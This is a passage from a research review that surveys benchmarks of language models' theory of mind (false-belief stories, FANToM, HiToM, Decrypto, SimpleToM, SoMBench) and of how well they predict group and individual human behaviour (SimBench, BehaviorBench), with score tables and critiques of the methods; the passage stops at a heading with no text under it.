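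Instruction tuning partly corrects the bias, mainly by improving answers to "goes to get" passages in which the character missed the move. Training for reasoning makes those answers worse and strengthens the bias, even though reasoning models have higher average accuracy than base models. The test may be unfair to reasoning models because it scores only the next word, so they can't write out the steps they were trained to write.

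### When the ability appears in training

Some developers also publish copies of a model saved at intervals during pre-training, so researchers can see when a skill appears. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used such copies to follow seven models in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. Four were Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The other three were OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

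The Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and only late in pre-training. A model seems to need both many parameters and a great deal of training text to improve. That may explain why the amount of text had no clear effect in the 41-model study, which didn't test whether extra text helps large models more than small ones.

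Some other skills appeared before belief reasoning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that an OLMo 2 model passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief passages. Rivière and colleagues asked the 13-billion-parameter model simple questions about the scene, such as where the object was at the end of the story. It generally learned to answer these before questions about beliefs, and answered them better. This order makes sense, because working out where David expects the wine to be requires knowing where he put it. It also counts mildly against the idea that pre-training produces theory of mind almost at once. But neither team tracked mathematics or coding during the same training runs, so their results don't show whether belief reasoning came before or after those skills.

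The final results were inconsistent. When asked who had put the object in its original place, the 13-billion-parameter model tended to name the character who later moved it. In the wine story, this means answering that Marta put the wine in the garage, when David did. When asked where Marta thinks the wine is, the model favoured the garage, though she had moved it to the fridge herself. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had been out, although his absence has no bearing on what Marta knows. In 2023, Ullman found a similar mistake in GPT-3.5, which gave a 99% probability that a man who had moved a cat from a basket to a box would think the cat was still in the basket.

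The bias and the skill also grew together. Late in the 13-billion-parameter model's pre-training, accuracy suddenly fell on "thinks" passages in which the character had seen the move. At about the same time, it suddenly rose on "goes to get" passages in which the character had missed the move. These "goes to get" passages are the set's best test of belief reasoning, because the verb doesn't suggest that anyone is mistaken. Post-training then raised accuracy on them further.

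### Whether the test measures a social skill

Keeping track of an outdated belief may not require anything specifically social. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of problem. In one, Alice sees a food truck, drives off, and doesn't see it move to another street. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third is a few lines of Python code in which one variable is a copy of another that later changes. The copy keeps the old value, just as Alice's belief and the photograph keep the truck's old location.

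The researchers worked mainly with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They studied its attention heads, which carry information between words, by swapping each head's output between matched prompts to see whether the answer changed. Largely the same heads mattered in all three problems. One group in the middle layers signalled that something had become outdated, and another in later layers looked up the answer. The researchers then extracted the "outdated" signal from one kind of problem and added it to another. On belief stories, the signal from photographs shifted answers 111% as much as the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from Python code 75% as much.

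If larger models do better on false-belief tasks because they keep better track of what has changed, the improvement is part of their general competence. Scores on these tasks should then rise roughly in step with skills such as following a program, and any additional gain in theory of mind would have to come from something the tasks don't measure. Sahin and colleagues found no mechanism specific to beliefs, but they caution that one could still exist, and that their stories were so regular that a model might get by with an abstract template. Other evidence indicates that models represent beliefs separately from facts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers could read both a character's belief and the true state of the world from a model's internal activity. Later work found that such representations of belief became more reliable with model size and instruction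 tuning, though models could still build them from general-purpose mechanisms.

The passages cover very little of theory of mind. All 192 are variations on 12 stories about an object that moves, and each has two possible answers. They don't test whether a model can infer what someone wants, feels or intends, or what one person believes about another's beliefs. The text also includes every fact the model needs, whereas in a conversation the model would have to infer what the other person knows from what they say.

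The samples of models are limited too. The 41 models come from only five families, and many are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, so they amount to fewer than 41 independent cases. Even the largest model in these studies of open-weight families has only 72 billion parameters, less than half the estimated 175 billion of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, though newer models are trained on far more text. Leading commercial models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, so 74.5% is not the upper limit for language models in general.

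## Belief-reasoning tests on recent frontier models

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from training reasoning models on problems whose answers can be checked. If this training also improves performance on social tests, theory of mind should roughly keep pace with general competence; otherwise, it should fall behind as developers rely more on such training. Tests on small open-weight models can't show which is happening, so the evidence has to come from leading commercial models and reasoning models.

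### Following who knows what

FANToM, a benchmark that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether a model can keep track of what people know as they join and leave a conversation. Each conversation is small talk among several participants. Typically someone leaves, the others share a piece of information, and the person returns. The model reads the whole conversation, including the part that person missed. Belief questions ask what a participant thinks about the missed information. Answerability questions ask who could answer a factual question about it, and information-access questions state the information and ask who has it. Some questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, while others require a free-form answer or a list of names.

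The benchmark's strict "All" score gives credit for a set of questions only if the model answers every one correctly. The answers all follow from the same facts about who was present, so a model that gets only some right probably hasn't worked out who knows what. In 2023, GPT-4 had the highest score of any model, 12.3%, and graduate students scored 87.5%. In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%.

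Strict scoring makes improvement look larger than scoring each question separately would. If each set had ten questions and mistakes were independent, a strict score of 12.3% would correspond to 81% of individual questions right. GPT-5.5's 67.4% would correspond to 96%, and the students' 87.5% to 98.7%, so GPT-5.5 would still make about three times as many mistakes as the students. These estimates are rough because real mistakes cluster in difficult conversations.

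The results from the two years are also not perfectly comparable. The rerun used 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, sampled to preserve the mix of difficulty. It also used a small language model for grading, in place of the original automatic method of matching words and comparing text similarity. If the new grader is more lenient, that could account for some of the 55-point rise since 2023, but hardly all of it. With 174 sets, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, which is too wide to rank the leading models but much smaller than the 20-point gap between GPT-5.5 and people.

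The models did much better on belief questions with two options than on questions that required a list of names. The students scored about the same on every type, as one would expect if they answered every question from a single picture of the conversation.

The models made two main kinds of mistake. One was failing to account for someone's absence. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a village in Ecuador changed his priorities before Nathaniel joins. Claude Opus 4.8 treated Nathaniel as knowing about this because Josue had told the group. The other mistake was being too cautious about what participants knew. In another conversation, Tatianna tells three people how she used her own hardships to help others, and one of them, Jada, praises her for it. GPT-5.5 answered as if hearing this exchange was not enough for another participant, Cash, to know about it. On list questions,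 leaving out even one name for this reason makes the whole answer wrong.

Some answers in the test's key are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there, and she then leaves. Nina arrives later and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition, because she was absent when he explained it. A model answered that Collin thinks she does know it, since he seems to mistake her for Elena, and this answer is arguably better. One reader of the results objected that such cases aren't failures to track beliefs, because the key's answer is based on who was present and the model's on who Collin thinks he is talking to. The person who ran the test agreed and suggested that graders also look at the reasoning behind an answer. But the students were graded against the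 same key and still scored 87.5%, so the doubtful answers probably explain only part of the gap.

Scoring also affects how fast models seem to improve. *ZenGen* (2026), a technical report on social reasoning in language models, turned all of FANToM's questions into multiple choice and counted each separately. On that measure, the frontier model GPT-5.5 scored 86.7%, only 7.1 points above Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 79.6%. The strict score, by contrast, rose more than fivefold in three years.

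### Whether longer reasoning helps

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, testing nine models on three benchmarks. HiToM uses stories in which some characters lie, and its hardest questions concern fourth-order beliefs, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks the pumpkin is. ToMATO's questions are about the thoughts and feelings of characters that language models played in conversations. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states in short stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the direct model first and the reasoning model second.

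| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

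Reasoning models scored higher than their non-reasoning counterparts in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every comparison on ToMATO, and higher in two of five on HiToM. Averaged over all fifteen comparisons, the difference was less than half a percentage point. In mathematics and coding, by contrast, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperforms the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3.

More reasoning seemed to lower accuracy on HiToM. Raising o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%, but made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. Gong and colleagues suggest that a model can check the steps of a proof as it goes, while a story about beliefs offers little to check, so a long chain of reasoning gives the model more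 chances to abandon a correct first impression.

They also found that answer options could mislead reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on HiToM rose from 54.9% to 69.1% when the options were removed. This may be because, in its written reasoning, the model searched for ways to justify the options when it had them but worked through the story in order when it didn't.

However, a limit on output length may have caused some of the apparent harm. Gong and colleagues capped most models' output at 2,048 tokens, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM cluster around that length, so the limit may often have stopped the model before it reached an answer. This would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved so much when they made it answer at 1,500 tokens. The limit may also have affected o3, if o3's hidden reasoning counted as output.

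The results in *ZenGen* support this explanation. With a limit of 32,768 tokens and reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scored 66.3% on HiToM, 18 points higher than in Gong and colleagues' test, and Qwen3-32B scored 74.3%, 6 points higher. On ToMBench, where the questions require less reasoning, their scores were only 2 points and 1 point higher. The two teams' methods also differed in other ways, so the token limit may not explain the whole gain. It also doesn't obviously explain why scores were lower with reasoning on in every comparison on ToMATO, where long answers were less strongly associated with errors.

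De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) take a more favourable view of reasoning in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave psychological tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, and tested Claude with reasoning on and off. On classic false-belief stories, and on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, the models answered nearly every question correctly, so those tests no longer distinguish between them.

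The more useful test consisted of 14 new questions based on Ullman's altered stories, on which GPT-3.5 had failed in 2023. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer, citing the fact that Jake had packed the box himself, and received half a point. De Haan and colleagues conclude that models already have much of the ability, and that reasoning helps them find the right answer more reliably.

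A 3-point difference on 14 questions is weak evidence by itself, and reasoning didn't fix every error. In another story, which every model failed, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and its reasoning summary called the story a "classic false belief task". The researchers suggest that the right answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. The summary also fits a simpler explanation, that Claude recognised a famous test and gave the test's usual answer.

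De Haan and colleagues also drew on published benchmark scores, which more strongly suggest that reasoning helps. On FANToM's strict score, the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 reached 44.4% and 37.9%, while GPT-4o reached 11.1%, slightly less than GPT-4 in 2023. The large rise since 2023 therefore seems to have begun with reasoning models. But o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored no higher than 1.9%, even at its highest effort setting.

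Some of the improvement on other benchmarks comes from a change in bias. On a reworded set of stories about moved objects, o1-preview answered 100% of false-belief questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.5%. On true-belief questions, o1-preview scored 36% and GPT-4o 80.5%. o1-preview still has the higher average, 68.0% to 59.5%, but a test with only false-belief questions would have shown a lead of 61.5 points instead of 8.5. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same trade-off when comparing smaller and larger open models.

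### A game of hints

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests models with a word game. Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code in which each digit refers to a keyword by its position. For the code 2-3-4, she might give the hints "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and their opponent, Eve, both try to guess the code from the hints. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all the earlier hints and codes. The team loses if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and wins if it survives eight turns. Alice therefore has to give hints that Bob can understand because he knows the keywords, but that Eve can't.

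The game includes three belief tasks. Two follow a test in which children find pencils in a sweet box and then have to say what they, or another child, thought was inside before it was opened. In the game, a model playing Eve guesses the keywords and then learns the real ones. It then has to say what it had thought before, and separately what a second Eve would think. Any answer except the real keywords passes the lenient standard, while the strict standard requires the answer to match the model's original guess. In the third task, a model playing Alice predicts what code Eve will guess.

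Most models did well on the lenient standard. Llama 3.1-70B, an older model without reasoning training, scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 and o1. No model exceeded 10% on the strict standard. In the third task, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, but she did so on about 52%. They predicted this even for the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only guess at random. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. The prediction also implies a failure to plan, because a player who expects Eve to understand the hints should choose different ones.

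The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* keeps the conclusion that newer reasoning models are significantly worse at these tasks than older ones. That conclusion depends heavily on Llama, whose record was mixed. Llama was worse than the others at predicting Eve's exact guess. But Eve guesses the true code about 52% of the time, so a model that always predicts the true code will be right that often without considering what she knows. Llama may have scored lower partly because it was the only model trying to predict her mistakes.

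Reasoning models were better at the game itself. The researchers recorded ten games between human teams and a model playing Eve, then replayed them with other models in her place. DeepSeek-R1 guessed 15 codes and Claude 3.7 guessed 14, compared with 10 for GPT-4o and about 8 for Llama. In Bob's place, Claude misunderstood the human hints about 13 times, compared with 11 for the human players and 17 for GPT-4o. Ten games are a small sample, but they suggest that reasoning can help models play a game that depends on other people's intentions, even though they still have difficulty with questions about those people's beliefs.

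### Why the studies disagree

Model size may explain part of the conflict. In Gong and colleagues' results on HiToM, o3 beat GPT-4o while o4-mini lost to it, and reasoning helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but hurt the 8-billion one. On FANToM, o1-preview did well and o3-mini failed almost completely. DeepSeek-R1, a large model, also lost on HiToM, but its result is the most likely to have been distorted by the limit on answer length. A study with many small reasoning models will therefore tend to find less benefit from reasoning than one with large models.

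The tasks also differ in what makes them hard. FANToM's strict score and HiToM require a model to keep track of many facts about who was where and who said what, and writing out the steps helps if the model has room to finish. Decrypto's third task has little to keep track of, but it is hard because the model knows the keywords and has to reason as someone who doesn't. A longer chain of reasoning can start from the wrong point of view and stay there. The flower story is similar because the model has to notice that a familiar pattern doesn't apply.

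On this reading, the methods behind recent gains in mathematics and coding carry over to theory of mind, but less reliably. They help most with keeping track of information, which social reasoning requires just as other kinds of reasoning do. This fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that a model solved false-belief stories with the same mechanisms it used for photographs and computer code.

### Stating a belief and using it

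*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separately tests whether models can infer what someone knows and whether they can use that to predict and judge the person's behaviour. It uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the closed can.

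The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5 in an updated version. The leading models answered more than 95% of the awareness questions correctly, but accuracy fell by at least 30% on the behaviour question, even for strong models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Smaller models did worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 93.0% on awareness, 40.6% on behaviour and 22.3% on judgment.

Scores far below the 50% expected from guessing mean that the model keeps making the same mistake. It correctly answers that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but then predicts that she will report it and judges her unreasonable for paying. In those later answers, the model uses information about the can that Mary doesn't have. The models playing Alice in Decrypto made a similar mistake.

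Reasoning before answering seems to help here, but not consistently. Only o1-preview scored above 80% on behaviour (84.1%), while GPT-5, which also reasons first, was among the models with a large drop. A high score on questions about awareness is therefore weak evidence of planning theory of mind, which interactive tests such as Moore and colleagues' persuasion game measure more directly.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's answers come from a single model of how minds work. A person with such a model can use it to predict actions from beliefs and desires, and to infer beliefs and desires from actions. It should also work in any setting. The tests were run in November 2024 and used two simple worlds.

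In the first world, a character can open a nearby box or walk about 50 steps to a basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both, and the character has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit. In the second, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every situation in one world has a counterpart in the other. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of facts, beliefs and desires in each world and recorded the probability it assigned to each action.

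In both worlds, GPT-4o's predictions fit a rule that combined beliefs, desires and costs, as people do, better than they fit simpler rules that left one of these out. But the correlation between its predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation between the worlds was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

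These two worlds are less alike than the design requires. Walking 50 steps is a much smaller burden than waiting an extra 85 minutes. Someone who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action romance. A sensible person might therefore choose differently in the two worlds, and the study had no human participants, so it can't show how much people's choices would differ.

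A third experiment avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within a single world. The researchers asked it to infer a belief or desire from an action, then checked whether it had earlier predicted the same action for someone with that belief or desire. Often it had not. This is better evidence that GPT-4o had no single model of minds, though it concerns only one system from 2024 without reasoning training. If the same is true of newer models, a high score on one social test is a poor reason to expect a high score on another, and no single benchmark can show how fast theory of mind is improving.

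### Twenty models on a harder test

SoMBench, a benchmark introduced in *ZenGen*, covers much more than moved objects. Its 3,481 Chinese-language questions about 284 scenarios range from beliefs, desires and emotions to bargaining, deception, group loyalty and social norms. Depending on the question, the model picks one correct option, picks all the correct options, judges a claim, or writes an explanation, which two automated judges grade.

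Of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 72.1%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed with 69.4% and 69.1%, then Claude Opus 4.5 with 64.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 63.5%. Qwen3-8B came last with 42.7%. Detecting inconsistent beliefs was the hardest of the 71 kinds of task, with an average score of 41.2%.

The test's developers looked for questions that models would fail, so the low scores don't show that models are bad at social reasoning. The developers rewrote many of the original questions, tried the new versions on several models and favoured the ones that produced errors. Reviewers with a background in psychology then checked that each question had a clear answer. About half of the final questions are these harder versions.

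The models' ranking is more informative than their absolute scores. Frontier models take most of the top places, as one would expect if social reasoning mostly follows general competence. But progress between versions was uneven. Claude Opus improved by 7 points from version 4.5 to 4.8, while GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4.

The scores for each question format need more caution because at least some of the published averages must be wrong. Weighted by the number of questions, the averages for the four formats come to about 69%, but the models' overall average is about 59%. Models reportedly averaged 94.5% when they had to choose one option and 55.6% when they had to find all the correct ones, which resembles their trouble with lists on FANToM.

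ZenGen also tested whether training methods from mathematics work on social questions. It trained four Qwen models first on worked examples of social reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and, for some questions, good reasoning. The first stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on fourth-order beliefs from 43.8% to 65.8%. After both stages, a 27-billion-parameter model averaged 79.8% across five social benchmarks, slightly above GPT-5.5's 78.4%.

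Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the tests, since part of the training material imitated the format of older benchmarks, though it didn't reuse their questions. The 27-billion-parameter model gained 10 points on EmoBench, an older test of emotional understanding, but only 5 on SoMBench, where it remained slightly behind GPT-5.5. Even so, training aimed at social tests let a fairly small model match a frontier model on them. Theory-of-mind scores can therefore outpace general competence because a developer trained for them, and they need not do so as models grow without such training.

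## Predicting human behaviour and inferring facts about users

Predicting people can mean forecasting the behaviour of a group or an individual. A model might forecast that 60% of a town will vote for a new swimming pool, or that the baker will vote against it because he complained about his taxes last week. A model can be good at one kind of forecast and poor at the other, since knowing how a town will vote overall is little help in predicting one resident's vote, and vice versa.

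### How groups answer

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one test of how well models predict a group's answers. The datasets include opinion surveys from Africa, Europe, Latin America and the United States, personality questionnaires, gambles, moral dilemmas and ratings of jokes. The prompt describes a group, such as American crowd workers, and a chat model estimates what percentage of the group chose each answer. The test has 7,167 questions about a dataset's whole pool of participants and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

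The score S measures how much closer the model comes to the real answers than an even split across the options would:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the distribution of people's answers, Q the model's prediction and U the even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other.

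One of the survey questions asks Americans about their household's finances. The percentages below are invented.

| Answer | People | Cautious model | Overconfident model | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live comfortably | 55 | 70 | 100 | 25 |
| Meet basic expenses with a little left over | 25 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Just meet basic expenses | 15 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Can't meet basic expenses | 5 | 5 | 0 | 25 |

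The even split is (30 + 0 + 10 + 20) / 2 = 30 points away from the people's answers. The cautious model is 15 points away and scores 100 × (1 − 15/30) = 50. The overconfident model is 45 points away and scores −50, although it correctly identified the most popular answer. The real benchmark divides by the even split's average distance across all questions in the same dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when people split evenly on a question.

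The best of 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On average, 19% of respondents would need to change their answers to match its predictions, compared with 35% to match an even split across the possible answers. Ten models scored below zero. Models did best at predicting stated opinions and worse at predicting choices, such as which gamble to take. On questions about conspiracy theories or the funniness of jokes, even the best models often did worse than an even split.

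The score compares models with an even split, so it can't show whether they predict groups better than people do. Forecasts of experiments provide some evidence. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. But when *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) had models play the participants, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect where the human studies had found one.

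### Size, computation and tuning

Hu and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the number of parameters raises S by about the same number of points. The Qwen2.5 family has the most sizes. The column headings are parameter counts in billions.

| Qwen2.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.8 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| Instruction-tuned | −12.0 | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 |

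The tuned models gained 21 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while the base models gained less than 5. The straight line is only approximate, since two thirds of the tuned models' gain came between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Scaling was also uneven in other model families. Google's tuned Gemma 3 model did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 scored lower with 70 billion than with 8 billion.

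Instruction tuning helped large models and hurt many small ones. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and tuning lowered scores on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues argue that this happens because pre-training rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while later training rewards it for finding one preferred answer. They estimate that the resulting narrower predictions lowered tuned models' scores by 1.7 points on average, while other effects of tuning raised them by 6.5.

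Some of that benefit probably comes from how the researchers obtained the predictions. For base models, they used the probability of each answer as the next word, but they had tuned models write out percentages. When they tried the first method on tuned models, scores fell sharply, often below zero. Part of the tuned models' lead may therefore come from their ability to state a percentage, which is a general skill at following instructions.

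Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, isolated the effect of scale better by comparing 85 models with the same design and training text. The computation used to train them varied a hundredfold. The researchers measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the real answers a higher probability, and fitted the formula

log(loss) ≈ β × log(computation) + α,

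where β is the rate of improvement and α the starting level. This simple line explained 97% of the variation in loss for behaviour in psychology experiments, 88% for people's later answers in a survey that followed them for decades, and 85% for opinions around the world.

Larger models came no closer to reproducing people's aversion to risk, and fine-tuning models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the tasks didn't change that. This may be because text contains much less evidence of how people choose between two gambles than of what they say they think. Models also improved more slowly with scale at predicting the opinions of populations that write little of the English-language web.

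Both studies also compared prediction with general competence. In 35 open base models, Ziems and colleagues found correlations from 0 to 0.85, depending on the task. Hu and colleagues compared SimBench scores with five other benchmarks and found the following correlations:

| Benchmark | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.86 |
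| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.48 |

This pattern suggests that predicting groups depends more on broad knowledge than on mathematical skill. But the correlations come from only eight models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from −0.3 to 0.9 for mathematics. The gap between them may be partly due to chance.

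### Why more reasoning may not help

More reasoning before answering made little difference on SimBench. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 at low effort to 28.99 at high effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.80 without reasoning to 39.46 with it. Asking models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3.

*OmniSimulator* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting users' decisions from long records of their past behaviour. Turning on reasoning mode in Qwen3 models of several sizes brought little or no consistent gain. The written reasoning was often generic justifications or shallow guesses about the user.

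Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models overestimate how rational people are, though they didn't test this. One gamble in their data shows how this could happen. On machine A, a player has a 95% chance of winning $26 and otherwise loses $1. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and $23 otherwise. A model that works out the averages gets $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B, and may predict that nearly everyone will choose A. But some people will choose B because they can't lose money on it, and others won't calculate anything. A model that is better at solving the problem may be more likely to give its own solution as the prediction.

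The same mistake can lose a game. In one task in *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they all pick 33, the best choice is 22, and continuing this reasoning leads to 0. Real players stop at different points, so a player who goes all the way to 0 usually loses. Against records of human play, GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, won 17% of games, while the newer reasoning model GPT-5.4 won 8%. Reasoning too many steps ahead could explain the drop, but other recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2, won 16%.

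Another possible cause is that models invent the wrong reasons. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used the reasons people gave, such as doubt that plant-based ingredients would protect them well enough, to predict whether they would buy a product. People's real reasons gave the best predictions, and reasons made up by language models often made the predictions worse. A model that reasons at length about a stranger has to make up reasons in much the same way.

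Training for reasoning also rewards finding one right answer, whereas a forecast of how a group will answer is a distribution of answers. Like the belief stories that Gong and colleagues used, such a forecast involves few intermediate steps that can be checked. If prediction depends on knowledge and on preserving that distribution, progress in reasoning will help with it less than with mathematics or coding.

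### Predicting one person's answers

Huang and colleagues also tested 20 models on predicting individuals' answers to a 50-question personality questionnaire. One version gives the model only facts such as the person's age and gender. Another gives it the person's answers to 49 of the questions and has it predict the remaining one. Each question has five possible answers, so random guessing is right 20% of the time. The table compares the percentage of correct predictions with scores on multiple-choice questions from an economics contest.

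| Model | Demographics only | 49 other answers | Economics contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.3 | 37.2 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.4 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.0 | 45.9 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.2 | 46.4 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4 | 48.0 | 94.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.7 | 45.1 | 95.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 95.2 |

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, accuracy rose by 17 points in economics but by only 1 point at predicting the missing answer, which is well within the margin of error. The difference remains in log-odds, where the gains were about 1.8 and 0.04. GPT-5.4 also did no better than GPT-4.1 at matching the overall spread of people's answers to these questions.

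Better information helped much more than a better model. Giving GPT-4.1 the other 49 answers instead of demographics raised its accuracy by 17 points. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) also found that descriptions of a person explain little of how individuals differ, but that frontier models improve substantially when given real answers from the same survey. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), models predicted how effective individual people would find certain messages. Their accuracy was 24% to 39% without personal data and in the low to mid 40s with it.

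People don't always give the same answer twice, so the accuracy of individual predictions may have a ceiling below 100%, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about randomness implies. But the models had not quite reached that ceiling. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on behavioural data, individual predictions improved by 4% to 12%, and predictions of the spread by 46% to 63%.

Training of this kind doesn't always carry over to new tasks. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. A 14-billion-parameter model matched the distribution of people's answers in studies outside its training data 13% better than GPT-4o did. But two versions of that model were right only 26% and 38% of the time on BehaviorBench's missing-answer task.

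Claims that a model can act as someone's "digital twin" need a comparison with simply predicting the average person's answer for everyone. If most people choose 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, a model that always predicts 4 will have a small average error without using any information about individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' predictions of personality answers stayed close to such averages. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

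*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports an average error of 0.97 on a seven-point scale for twins of crowd workers and calls this highly accurate, which may be too generous. If 40% of people chose 4, 20% each chose 3 and 5, and 10% each chose 2 and 6, always predicting 4 would give an average error of 0.8. The reported figure also covers only the half of the questions on which the model was confident.

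### Inferring who someone is

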